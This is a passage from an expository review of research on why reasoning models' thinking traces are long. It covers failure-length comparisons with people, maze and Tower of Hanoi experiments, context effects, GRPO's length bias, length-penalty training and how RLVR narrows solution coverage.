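Success and failure showed a sharper difference. In the four models with the most data, wrong traces were longer than right ones by 1.47 to 3.13 standard deviations, measured on a logarithmic scale. For people the difference was −0.10, meaning that their failed attempts were very slightly shorter. These figures mix easy and hard puzzles, just as the averages of 2,800 and 9,200 tokens do, so Wang also compared attempts at the same puzzle. Converted from logarithms to ratios, the results look like this:

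| | Wrong attempts compared with right ones, all puzzles mixed | Wrong attempts compared with right ones, same puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8% shorter | 21% shorter |
| Reasoning models | 118% longer | 26% longer |

Most of the models' raw difference disappears when the puzzle is held constant, but the remaining difference is still in the opposite direction from the human pattern. The size of the contrast between people and models depends on the statistical method, but its sign was the same in every version Wang tried.

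Even the 26% figure needs careful interpretation. The data contain only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the figure compares one model that solved a puzzle with another that failed it. It can't show whether DeepSeek-R1, say, writes more on its own failed attempts at a puzzle than on its successful ones. Comparing attempts at the same puzzle also doesn't control for difficulty, since a puzzle can be easy for one model and hard for another. The models failed most of the time, too. Alibaba's QwQ-32B got 380 of its 400 answers wrong, which leaves 20 successes to compare.

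The human pattern seems to come partly from people giving up. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people stopped early while others kept working and still failed. When Wang controlled for the number of edits, the difference in time between solved and failed attempts at the same puzzle roughly halved. Across puzzles, however, people solved the easier ones both faster and more often. This nearly cancels the difference within puzzles, so the raw human difference is small.

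Results were less consistent on two other tasks. On INTUIT, which asks for physical and social inferences from short stories, the models again wrote more when they failed, but there was only weak evidence of the reverse pattern in people. On Cortes, which tests reasoning about relations between things, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed each group separately, but the result for the models reversed when he analysed the groups together. Each model made only 5 to 8 errors on Cortes, so both results for the models rest on very few failures.

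Wang also found that, at comparable lengths, wrong traces on H-ARC had 0.43 more hedging expressions, such as "wait" and "hmm", per 1,000 characters than correct ones. Wrong traces on Cortes repeated more of their own five-word sequences. This resembles the late clusters of backtracking that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found in Qwen3-8B's failed attempts at AIME problems. But DeepSeek-V3, which has no thinking trace, also wrote longer outputs when it failed on Cortes, by 1.41 standard deviations. Longer failures may therefore be a general feature of language models that reasoning training preserves or strengthens rather than creates.

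Wang's explanation is that the models keep treating another step as worthwhile after people would have stopped. The extra steps could be real search if they raise the chance of success on average, or trained habit if they don't. To find out which, Wang proposes randomly assigning token limits to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem.

### Difficulty or familiarity

Problems that take people a long time are often unusual as well as difficult. A model might write more on them because they need more work or because they are unlike its training data. According to the familiarity hypothesis, the unlikeness to training data matters more. *Beyond Semantics* argues for this hypothesis, and Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested it on a model trained only on data they had made.

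The task was to find a path across a 30 × 30 grid in which each cell is either free or a wall. A standard algorithm, A\*, solves such problems. It keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left. Palod and colleagues made A\* write a line whenever it added a cell to the list or explored one. The length of this record is proportional to the number of operations A\* needs, so it measures difficulty exactly, without relying on people's solving times or graders' opinions.

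They generated 500,000 mazes with Wilson's algorithm and trained a model on them, with each maze paired with its A\* record and shortest path. The model's roughly 380 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, started at random values, so it had never seen any other text. On 1,000 new Wilson mazes, it found a valid path 80% of the time, and the length of its traces roughly followed the length of the A\* records.

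Palod and colleagues then gave the model 100 grids with no walls, and it solved 5. On some of the easiest grids, it wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit without giving a path. They also tried mazes built by other procedures. On mazes in the style of an earlier project called Searchformer, trace length was no longer related to the number of A\* operations. They conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation the problem requires.

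The model failed on 95 of 100 empty grids, even though a person would see the path at once. Empty grids are unfamiliar to this model, since a Wilson maze has walls everywhere and only one route between any two points. With so many failures, the trace lengths mostly reflect how the model fails and are little evidence of how it would distribute its effort over problems it can solve.

Palod and colleagues also point out that almost no traces on the empty grids were as long as the matching A\* record, and they treat this as a sign that the correlation is very low. This doesn't follow, because two quantities can be correlated without being equal. If a model always wrote twice as much as A\*, its trace lengths would correlate perfectly with A\*'s but never match them. The results on Searchformer-style mazes are better evidence, because there the researchers describe trace length as varying independently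 of difficulty, not merely as too long.

It is less clear how far the results from this small model apply to large ones. Palod and colleagues trained it to copy the records of one algorithm on one kind of maze. Developers train a large reasoning model on a vast range of text, then reward it for correct answers to many kinds of problem. It may have learned general ways to recognize that a problem is unfinished, and far fewer problems will be as unlike its training data as an empty grid was for the maze model. The experiment didn't include RLVR, so it can't show how RLVR affects trace length.

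On the other hand, the small model had an unusually good opportunity to learn a link between length and difficulty, because every training example contained a trace of exactly the right length. RLVR provides no such examples. If the link can fail on unfamiliar mazes even after 500,000 correct demonstrations, we shouldn't assume that it holds for a large model on unfamiliar problems. The experiment shows that imitation alone can produce a close match between length and difficulty on familiar problems, but not that every such match arises this way.

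Familiarity could also explain the weak correlation between trace length and human solving time on H-ARC, because puzzles that take people longer may be further from the models' training data. The closest available way to separate familiarity from difficulty in large models is to alter a benchmark question without making it harder and see whether the trace gets longer.

### Traces that get shorter near failure

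While Palod and colleagues changed the layout of their mazes, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made puzzles larger without changing the rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they tested reasoning models including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

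The traces grew longer as the puzzles got larger, then began to shorten near the size at which accuracy fell to zero, although the models had plenty of their token allowance left. The researchers interpreted this as a limit on the models' ability to reason more as problems get harder. If they are right, a short trace could mean that a problem is easy for a model or far too hard.

Ballon and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect in ordinary mathematics, where o1-mini and o3-mini used more tokens on third-tier geometry problems than on the harder fourth-tier ones. The finding that failed traces on H-ARC are longer than successful ones is compatible with this, because it compares attempts at the same puzzle. The Apple researchers compared puzzles of increasing size, and the models failed most of them once they were large enough.

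The paper drew objections within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the experiment had partly measured how much text a model can write. The models had to list every move, and some wrote that they were stopping because the list would be too long. Models could solve a 15-disk tower when asked instead for a short program that would print the moves. Lawsen also pointed out that another puzzle, River Crossing, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, but models still scored zero for not solving those versions.

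The objection about River Crossing is correct, and it rules out the largest versions of that puzzle as evidence. The objection about output length holds only for the taller towers. At about ten tokens per move, a 13-disk tower needs roughly 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models had. A 10-disk tower needs only about 10,000, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing there. Still, the objection offers another explanation for the shorter traces. A model that works out the pattern but describes the method, because the full list of moves would be enormous, will write less and score nothing. Its short trace would then be a result of how the researchers marked the answers rather than a limit on its reasoning.

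The same paper contains some evidence for the familiarity hypothesis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a 5-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers suggest that River Crossing puzzles of that size are rare on the web, whereas the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. However, a simple rule solves the Tower of Hanoi at every size, while River Crossing requires some search. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles, and the comparison can't separate familiarity from the amount of search required. All of these models are also well over a year old, so the sizes at which they failed are weak evidence about current models.

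### The same problem in a different context

Trace length can change a great deal even when the model and the problem stay the same. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models the same questions in different contexts. Each question appeared alone, after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays, as the second question in a conversation about unrelated problems, or in the same prompt as another problem. Across two benchmarks, traces were shorter than when the question appeared alone in 29 of 30 comparisons, by as much as 74%. The exception was Kimi K2 Thinking, whose traces on one set of olympiad problems were 3% longer in a conversation.

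The GPQA-Diamond results show that the size of a cut in trace length is a poor predictor of how much accuracy is lost. Each cell gives accuracy and average trace length in tokens.

| Model | Question alone | After Shakespeare | Second in a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6%, 12,927 | 89.6%, 10,922 | 88.7%, 3,334 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1%, 12,364 | 82.1%, 6,939 | 83.8%, 4,722 |
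| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1%, 3,638 | 82.6%, 2,047 | 78.5%, 1,353 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6%, 11,121 | 78.0%, 7,619 | 73.2%, 4,669 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3%, 10,762 | 57.6%, 3,711 | 72.5%, 4,476 |

Gemini wrote about a quarter as much in a conversation and lost less than one point, a difference too small to be meaningful on 198 questions. Most of its usual trace on this benchmark therefore seems unnecessary for getting the answer right. Kimi K2 Thinking's traces were 58% shorter, and it lost more than 8 points.

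gpt-oss-120b's traces were only 17% shorter after the long, irrelevant Shakespeare passage than in a conversation, but its accuracy was 15 points lower. The passage must have hurt accuracy in some way besides shortening the traces, so these results aren't a clean test of what happens when a model thinks less.

Rodionov and colleagues found no sign that the models had misunderstood the questions. In the traces they read, the model briefly mentioned the irrelevant text and dismissed it. Most of the shortening came after the first candidate answer, where the models did less checking. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, adding the Shakespeare passage shortened the text before that answer by 12% and the text after it by 36%.

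To test whether the context itself discouraged checking, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had the model write the ending again, varying only the amount of irrelevant text before the question. The model ended its trace within 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text and 46% of the time with about 16,000 tokens of it. The share of continuations containing "Wait" fell from 11% to 5%. Since the reasoning up to that point was identical, the need for more checking can't alone have determined whether the model kept checking.

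That makes it harder to interpret the checking phase as a considered response to doubt, but it doesn't mean the checking is useless. In another test on 30 olympiad problems, with 50 runs of each, accuracy dropped after the Shakespeare passage mainly on the medium and hard problems. The models may have skipped checks that those problems required, or the extra text may have interfered with the solution.

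Even a few hundred extra tokens of distraction shortened Qwen3.5-27B's traces on MATH-500 by 18%. Two laboratories that put different instructions around the same question could easily report lengths that far apart for the same model. Benchmarks usually pose each question alone, which is when these models write the most, so published trace lengths may overstate how much a model thinks in the middle of a long conversation.

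Rodionov and colleagues also tested three versions of Olmo 3 7B from successive stages of its training. The version trained on worked examples, before any reinforcement learning, already produced 29% shorter traces on MATH-500 after the Shakespeare passage. In the final version, which had gone through reinforcement learning, the reduction was 22%. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't create this model's sensitivity to context. Over the later stages of training, however, its traces on standalone questions grew from 2,671 tokens to 3,664, while accuracy rose from 94.5% to 95.2%.

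## How reinforcement learning makes traces longer

RLVR doesn't normally reward length, yet traces such as Olmo 3's grow during training. This may be because longer search solves more problems. But the formula that turns rewards into model updates can also favour length, and habits that help on hard problems can spread to easy ones.

### The GRPO formula

DeepSeek's RLVR algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. The score is the attempt's advantage:

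Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, either 1 or 0. Mean(R) and std(R) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

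Training then adjusts the model to increase this quantity:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) ]

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and E for the average over training problems and the model's attempts at them.
- G is the number of attempts in the group, oᵢ is the text of attempt i, and |oᵢ| is its length in tokens.
- ρᵢₜ is the probability that the updated model gives to token t of attempt i, divided by the probability the model gave it when it wrote the attempt.
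- The clip function holds that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. Taking the smaller of the two products (min) limits how much the model gains from moving far in one update.

The original version also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, but many later projects omit this penalty. At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so each token in attempt i has a weight proportional to Aᵢ/|oᵢ|. The update makes tokens with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

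### Why long wrong answers get off lightly

Liu and colleagues object to the division by |oᵢ|. Suppose the model makes two wrong attempts, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000, each with an advantage of −1. Each token in the short attempt gets −1/1,000 = −0.001, and each token in the long one gets −1/10,000 = −0.0001. Training therefore discourages each token in the long attempt only a tenth as strongly.

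Dividing by response length also favours short correct attempts, because each of their tokens gets a larger share of the positive advantage. The bias should therefore make right answers shorter and wrong answers longer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that responses then get longer overall when the model's accuracy is low and shorter when it is high.

Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions:

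J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Ãᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Ãᵢ ) ], with Ãᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R)

The code can divide by a constant, such as the token limit, instead of each attempt's length, so that tokens in the two wrong attempts get equal weight. The researchers dropped the standard deviation because dividing by it gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. When 1 attempt in 16 is correct, this division multiplies the advantage by about 4, compared with 2 when half the attempts are correct.

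"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a version that removes GRPO's bias toward long wrong answers, by training the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B with each on competition mathematics problems. Accuracy on five benchmarks was similar. Responses grew under both versions while the reward was rising quickly. When the reward began to improve more slowly, responses kept getting longer under GRPO but levelled off under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on the benchmarks were also much shorter under Dr. GRPO. Because responses still grew early in training without the bias, it can't explain all of the lengthening, even in this experiment.

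The problem may extend beyond GRPO. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. Some projects that reproduced R1-Zero's growing responses used this code.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, also attribute longer traces to the way GRPO spreads the advantage over tokens. They trained a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer, while correct answers grew only slightly, as expected from the length bias. When they trained the model only on its own correct answers, neither kind grew much. But that model solved only 53.6% of the puzzles, compared with 71.4% for the GRPO model, so leaving out the wrong answers removed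 something useful from the training along with the extra length.

R1-Zero fits the prediction less well. Liu and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek started from, on 500 mathematics questions. The average correct response grew from 621 characters to 4,965, and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, whereas the bias should have lengthened the wrong ones more. This isn't decisive, because a model can't predict which attempts will fail, so training that favours longer wrong answers could lengthen the right ones too. The averages also exclude responses that reached the token limit.

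The base model wrote "Aha" and "wait" in some of its responses before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's training made such words more common.

### Disagreement about the bias

A derivation in *Cliff* (2026) suggests that GRPO doesn't favour length for its own sake. A response ends when the model writes its end token, so strengthening any other token makes the model more likely to continue, and strengthening the end token makes it more likely to stop. If every token gets its attempt's full advantage, the total pressure towards longer responses in a group is

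Φ = N σ (L_cor − L_inc)

where N is the number of attempts, σ is the standard deviation of their rewards, and L_cor and L_inc are the average lengths of the correct and incorrect attempts. The pressure is positive only if correct attempts are longer than wrong attempts at the same problem. *Cliff* concludes that a model can't collect more reward simply by writing more.

This derivation omits the division by |oᵢ|, so it describes the corrected objective better than the original. It also doesn't show that the extra length helps, since correct attempts could be longer just because they include unnecessary rechecks.

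Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Balanced Aggregation* that removing the division causes a different bias. When every token counts equally, long attempts dominate the update, so if wrong attempts are longer than correct ones, the penalties outweigh the rewards. The researchers compared the original rule with an average over all the tokens in a group, using two models and two sets of training problems. With the average over all tokens, peak accuracy was higher in three of the four cases and lower in the fourth. The differences were between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points, small enough that chance could account for some of them.

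Averaging over all tokens can even make traces longer. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) switched to it, and their model's responses on AIME 2024 grew from 5,151 to 6,334 tokens while accuracy fell from 52.2% to 49.5%. Their model had already learned to write long traces by imitating DeepSeek-R1, whereas Liu and colleagues started from a model without that training. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* describes the effect of the bias in GRPO as fairly small, because correct and wrong attempts roughly balance in each update. So dividing by length can lengthen traces, but we can't assume that it explains any particular model's long traces.

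### Habits that spread to easy problems

A problem that a model always solves gives GRPO no direct training signal, because every advantage in the group is zero. Wu and colleagues tracked the length of a model's responses to problems it had solved on every attempt at the start of training. The responses still got longer on both training and test problems, an effect the researchers call length shift. It also happened when they trained the same starting model on worked examples without reinforcement learning, so the GRPO formula can't be the only cause.

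One proposed explanation for longer traces on easy problems is that a model uses the same parameters for every problem. On a hard problem, "wait" or "however" often introduces another line of reasoning that the model needs. Training makes such words more likely on easy problems too, so the model starts another line of reasoning even though it already has the answer.

To support the explanation, Wu and colleagues show that the number of "reasoning words" in responses rose along with length, both on problems the model always solved and on hard ones. This is weak evidence, because their list includes "if", "then", "all" and "therefore", and any longer text will contain more of those words.

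A training experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that trace lengths learned on some problems carry over to others. Its method, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, acts only on groups in which every attempt is correct. It cuts off any attempt that runs more than three standard deviations over the group's average length, then scores the shortened attempt again. For example, if the average is 2,000 tokens and the standard deviation is 500, the cutoff is 3,500. An attempt that loses its final answer scores 0, so training discourages it. The method changed fewer than 0.5% of the responses during training, all of them to problems the model was solving every time. Yet the model's traces also became shorter on AIME, where it often failed.

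Some of the growth in trace length on hard problems probably comes from useful search. Wu and colleagues found that responses grew more on problems the model solved less than 60% of the time than on those it always solved. A verbal habit alone wouldn't necessarily produce that difference, but it could if hard problems gave the model more occasions to write "wait".

### Which habits go with correct answers

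If training mainly improved the search, the habits it strengthened should be the ones that accompany correct answers. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested this on 15,282 traces from 15 small open models on six benchmarks, three using text and three using images. Some were reasoning models and the others were ordinary models, mostly from the same families. GPT-4o marked which of nine habits appeared in each trace.

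For each habit b, the researchers calculated its behavioural lift:

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

If a model is right in 70% of the traces where it corrects itself and in 60% of the others, self-correction has a lift of +10 percentage points. Lift measures an association, so a habit can have a high lift without causing any correct answers.

Three habits were much more common in the reasoning models than in the ordinary ones: self-correction, hypothesis testing (considering alternatives) and acknowledging uncertainty. Self-correction, for example, appeared in about 21% to 55% of the reasoning models' responses, depending on the benchmark, compared with 3% to 15% for the ordinary models. Confidence calibration (sounding as certain as the reasoning justifies), knowledge alignment (using the right facts or framework) and self-awareness (recognising missing information)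 had the highest lifts, but training had changed them much less. Nyandwi and colleagues call this mismatch the Amplification-Lift Gap.

The table gives the lifts for four of the habits on the text benchmarks. The last column comes from a follow-up in which the researchers took eight traces per problem from one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, and compared only traces on the same problem.

| Habit | Much more common in reasoning models? | Lift, all problems mixed (points) | Difference on the same problem (points) |
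|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | Yes | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Hypothesis testing | Yes | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | Yes | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Confidence calibration | No | +79.6 | +30.5 |

The gap looks much narrower in the last column. Models correct themselves more on hard problems, which they also fail more often, so mixing problems together hides some of the benefit of self-correction. On the same problem, self-correction predicts success almost as well as confidence calibration does. Doubt has almost no relation to success once the problem is held constant, so its negative lift probably comes mostly from problem difficulty.

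The figure for confidence calibration is also suspect. GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it judged whether a model's confidence was justified, and it's easy to call a model overconfident when you know its answer is wrong. Traces labelled "calibrated" were right 99.6% of the time and the others 20.0%, so the label is nearly equivalent to whether the answer was correct. Nyandwi and colleagues reply that GPT-4o rarely gave this label to lucky guesses, but GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses, so the two judgements aren't independent.

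Self-correction seems most useful after a mistake. Among traces in which GPT-4o found at least one failure of reasoning, those with self-correction were 39 percentage points more likely to end in a correct answer. On MATH-500, the reasoning models recovered from such failures 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary models. This is some of the best evidence that the added text helps models reach correct answers. On LogiQA2, a logic benchmark, the ordinary models did better overall (58.4% against 54.1%), partly by taking shortcuts that happened to work.

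As with length shift, habits such as self-correction appear before reinforcement learning. Nyandwi and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3 7B that had so far been trained only on examples. The version trained on reasoning traces corrected itself in 34.5% of its responses, compared with 1.0% for the version trained on ordinary answers. A long trace full of corrections may therefore partly imitate the model that wrote the examples.

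### Training for shorter traces

If much of the growth is habit, training should be able to remove it without making the model less accurate. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, changed the reward so that a correct answer earns

1 − α · s( (length − mean) / std )

and a wrong answer still earns 0. The mean and standard deviation are those of the correct answers to the same problem, so a hard problem can have long answers without a special penalty. The function s turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.1, a correct answer of average length earns 0.95, one two standard deviations longer earns about 0.91, and one two standard deviations shorter earns about 0.99. A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

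They applied this to two Qwen models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. After only 100 training steps, the larger one used about half as many tokens on GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, with similar accuracy. Token use fell less on AIME 2024. The strongest penalty they tried (α = 0.4) reduced accuracy noticeably more than the weaker ones, perhaps because the traces shrank faster than the model could adapt.

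The table compares these results with those of Wu and colleagues, whose 32-billion-parameter model was limited to 4,000 tokens per attempt during training. Each cell for the later models gives the change in average tokens, followed by the change in accuracy.

| Model and method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model, Arora and Zanette | about 4,000 → 2,800; down 1 point | about 14,000 → 9,000; down 2 points |
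| Qwen3-4B, Wu and colleagues | 5,197 → 2,203; 94.4% → 95.0% | 14,407 → 11,487; 73.4% → 74.1% |
| 32-billion-parameter model, Wu and colleagues | 3,557 → 861; 94.3% → 94.5% | 10,299 → 2,622; 72.4% → 65.3% |

The 32-billion-parameter model used about three quarters fewer tokens on both benchmarks. Its score did not fall on MATH-500, but it fell 7 points on AIME. When Wu and colleagues raised the limit to 8,000 tokens, the same model used 4,151 tokens on AIME and scored 73.2%, slightly above its original score. The model could therefore do without more than half of its usual trace even on hard problems, but cutting another 1,500 tokens lowered its score.

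In Wu and colleagues' most striking result, their smallest model went from 15,498 tokens to 3,342 on AIME 2024 while its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.1%. This result needs more caution because it compares a model before and after a long run of reinforcement learning, which could have improved it in other ways. In a fairer comparison, both versions had the extra training with the 8,000-token limit, but only one had the truncation method. The version with truncation used 5,151 tokens and scored 52.2%, while the other used 6,879 and scored 51.5%. Truncation itself therefore saved about a quarter of the tokens. Much of the remaining reduction probably came from the limit, since an attempt that reaches it without an answer earns nothing.

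Reinforcement learning can shorten traces as well as lengthen them. Arora and Zanette saw some shortening even with α = 0, when the reward did not depend on length. They suggest that their models, which had been trained to imitate R1 but not yet with reinforcement learning, still produced excess text that it could remove, or that the training problems were too easy.

### What the removed tokens were doing

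Since accuracy can survive such cuts, many of the removed tokens weren't necessary for reaching the answer. They may still have contributed in the original traces, because training may also have taught the model to do more with the tokens it kept. But 100 steps is very little training in which to learn new mathematics, so Arora and Zanette's models could probably already produce the shorter solutions and were generating longer ones instead.

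*ExpThink* (2026) offers a more direct measurement. Over about 55 steps of reinforcement learning, a model's average response fell from about 8,000 tokens to 6,300. The shortest correct response it had ever given to each problem fell from an average of 5,500 tokens to about 1,000. This second drop is weaker evidence than *ExpThink* suggests that the model was quickly learning to be concise, because a record low tends to fall with more attempts even if the model doesn't change, and a few of the shortest answers may have been lucky guesses. The figures still show that correct short responses were possible for many problems.

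In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models repeatedly, varying the strength of the length penalty. Accuracy on a single attempt often peaked at an intermediate length. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 when trained with a penalty that led to responses of about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% without a penalty, when its responses exceeded 12,000 tokens. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception and did about as well or slightly better without a penalty. The extra tokens may also have a benefit that single-attempt accuracy doesn't measure.

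The researchers also sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. By that measure, performance generally kept improving as responses got longer, even where accuracy on single attempts had stopped improving. Suppose a model with short traces attempts a problem ten times, giving the correct answer four times and the same wrong answer six times. A model with long traces might also be right four times but give six different wrong answers. Both are right on 40% of single attempts, but only the second model's most common answer is correct.

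On this evidence, a longer trace can move a model towards the right answer while giving it more chances to go wrong on any one attempt. Cutting the trace may therefore raise the benchmark score but lose some of the benefit of the search. Reinforcement learning can also make a model's attempts more alike.

Shortening a model's traces with little loss of accuracy doesn't show whether the model is reasoning efficiently or recalling answers, either. Arora and Zanette's models were built on Qwen2.5, so if the Qwen2.5 training data included MATH-500, recall could partly explain why they lost little accuracy on that benchmark.

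## How training on benchmark-like problems narrows the search

A benchmark problem usually has one checkable answer but several routes to it. RLVR rewards every route to the right answer equally, so nothing in the reward keeps the less common routes in use. A model that settles on one dependable route can score higher on single attempts (pass@1) while losing problems that only another route would solve, and the pass@1 score doesn't show that loss.

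### How a higher score can hide a loss

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before RLVR, solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 5%. After training, it solves A in 90% of its attempts and never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from (0.30 + 0.05)/2 = 0.175 to (0.90 + 0)/2 = 0.45.

The comparison reverses with 64 attempts. The formula pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k gives the probability of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. The base model almost certainly solves A, and it solves B with probability 1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 0.96, so its average pass@64 is about 0.98. The trained model always fails on B, so its average can't exceed 0.50.

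| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.473 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.529 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.778 | 0.500 |
| 64 | 0.981 | 0.500 |

These rates are invented, but *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Todd Zhou, 2026) offers a reason the model might stop solving B. If the model makes eight attempts at each problem, all eight fail on B about 66% of the time (0.95^8), compared with 6% on A. A group of identical rewards gives GRPO no direct training signal. Updates from problems like A still change parameters the model also uses for B, and can make B's correct route even rarer. This outcome isn't inevitable, because in the other third of groups at least one attempt on B succeeds and gets a large positive advantage.

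Todd Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the training part of Omni-MATH. On the test part, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 slipped from 69.1% to 68.3%, about as much as results vary between training runs. But pass@256 fell by 39 points on problems like B, which the base model solved in fewer than 10% of attempts, though often at least once in 256. The size of this loss is uncertain because the paper counts about 654 lost problems in this group but only about 201 across all problems. The paper's remedy still supports the explanation. When training kept the model close to the base model on problems where all eight base attempts had failed, pass@256 rose to 73.0% and pass@1 to 29.0%.

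### The origin of the dispute

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the argument over whether RLVR extends a model's ability or only sharpens it. The paper compared base models with RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and questions about images. Many of the mathematics models had been trained on the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and the tests included those two benchmarks. This is close to training for the benchmarks, even if no test questions leaked into the training data.

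The trained models solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts, but the base models passed them as attempts increased. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could inflate such results, so the researchers read the base model's work on the hardest AIME 2024 problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning.

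Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model use its existing solution routes more reliably but doesn't give it new ones. A falling pass@k isn't enough to establish this, because a model that learned some new solutions but lost more old ones could produce the same curve.

### Where the Countdown solutions go missing

Pass@k also doesn't show where in a trace the routes are lost. Zhou and Li (2026) investigated this in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* with the number puzzle Countdown, in a version where a solution must use each of three or four numbers exactly once. A program can list every valid solution to such a small puzzle, so they could measure coverage, the share of those solutions that a model finds in a set number of attempts, here 320.

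Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their first step, meaning the first number and the operation that follows it, and call each group an entrance family. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, the "4 ×" family includes 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. Other solutions start with 5 −, 7 × or 9 −.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and tested it on 150 new puzzles. They also used 135 puzzles to test saved copies of a similar model that another developer had trained with GRPO.

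| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

Coverage fell by 67% in the PPO run and by 43% in the GRPO run. The 67% drop is measured from step 50 rather than from the untrained model, which produced a validly formatted answer less than 3% of the time. RLVR therefore widened this model's range at first and then narrowed it to roughly where it began. Zhou and Li write that pass@1 rose more than fiftyfold between steps 50 and 275, but by their figures it rose less than sixfold. The rise exceeds fiftyfold only if measured from step 25, when pass@1 was 0.5%, or earlier.

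The test puzzles were new, so the single-attempt gains weren't benchmark overfitting in the strict sense. The model became better at Countdown but found fewer ways to solve the puzzles. On 58 puzzles that it could solve at both step 50 and step 275, coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6%.

The PPO model solved another 33 puzzles at step 50 but none of them at step 275, even with 2,048 attempts at each. These puzzles are weaker evidence of lost ability, because the late model never gave a readable answer to any of them and may have still been searching when it ran out of tokens. Training allowed 1,024 tokens per attempt, but the test allowed only 256. The token limit can't explain all of the narrowing, since the GRPO model had 1,024 tokens in the test and narrowed too.

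To locate the loss, Zhou and Li took valid solutions written by a program and measured how likely the model was to produce each token early and late in training. In the PPO run, the log-probability of tokens before the first operation fell by an average of 4.50, compared with 0.28 for later tokens. This means a typical token before the first operation became about 90 times less likely, and a typical later one about 1.3 times less likely. In the GRPO run, the average falls were 8.08 and 0.71.

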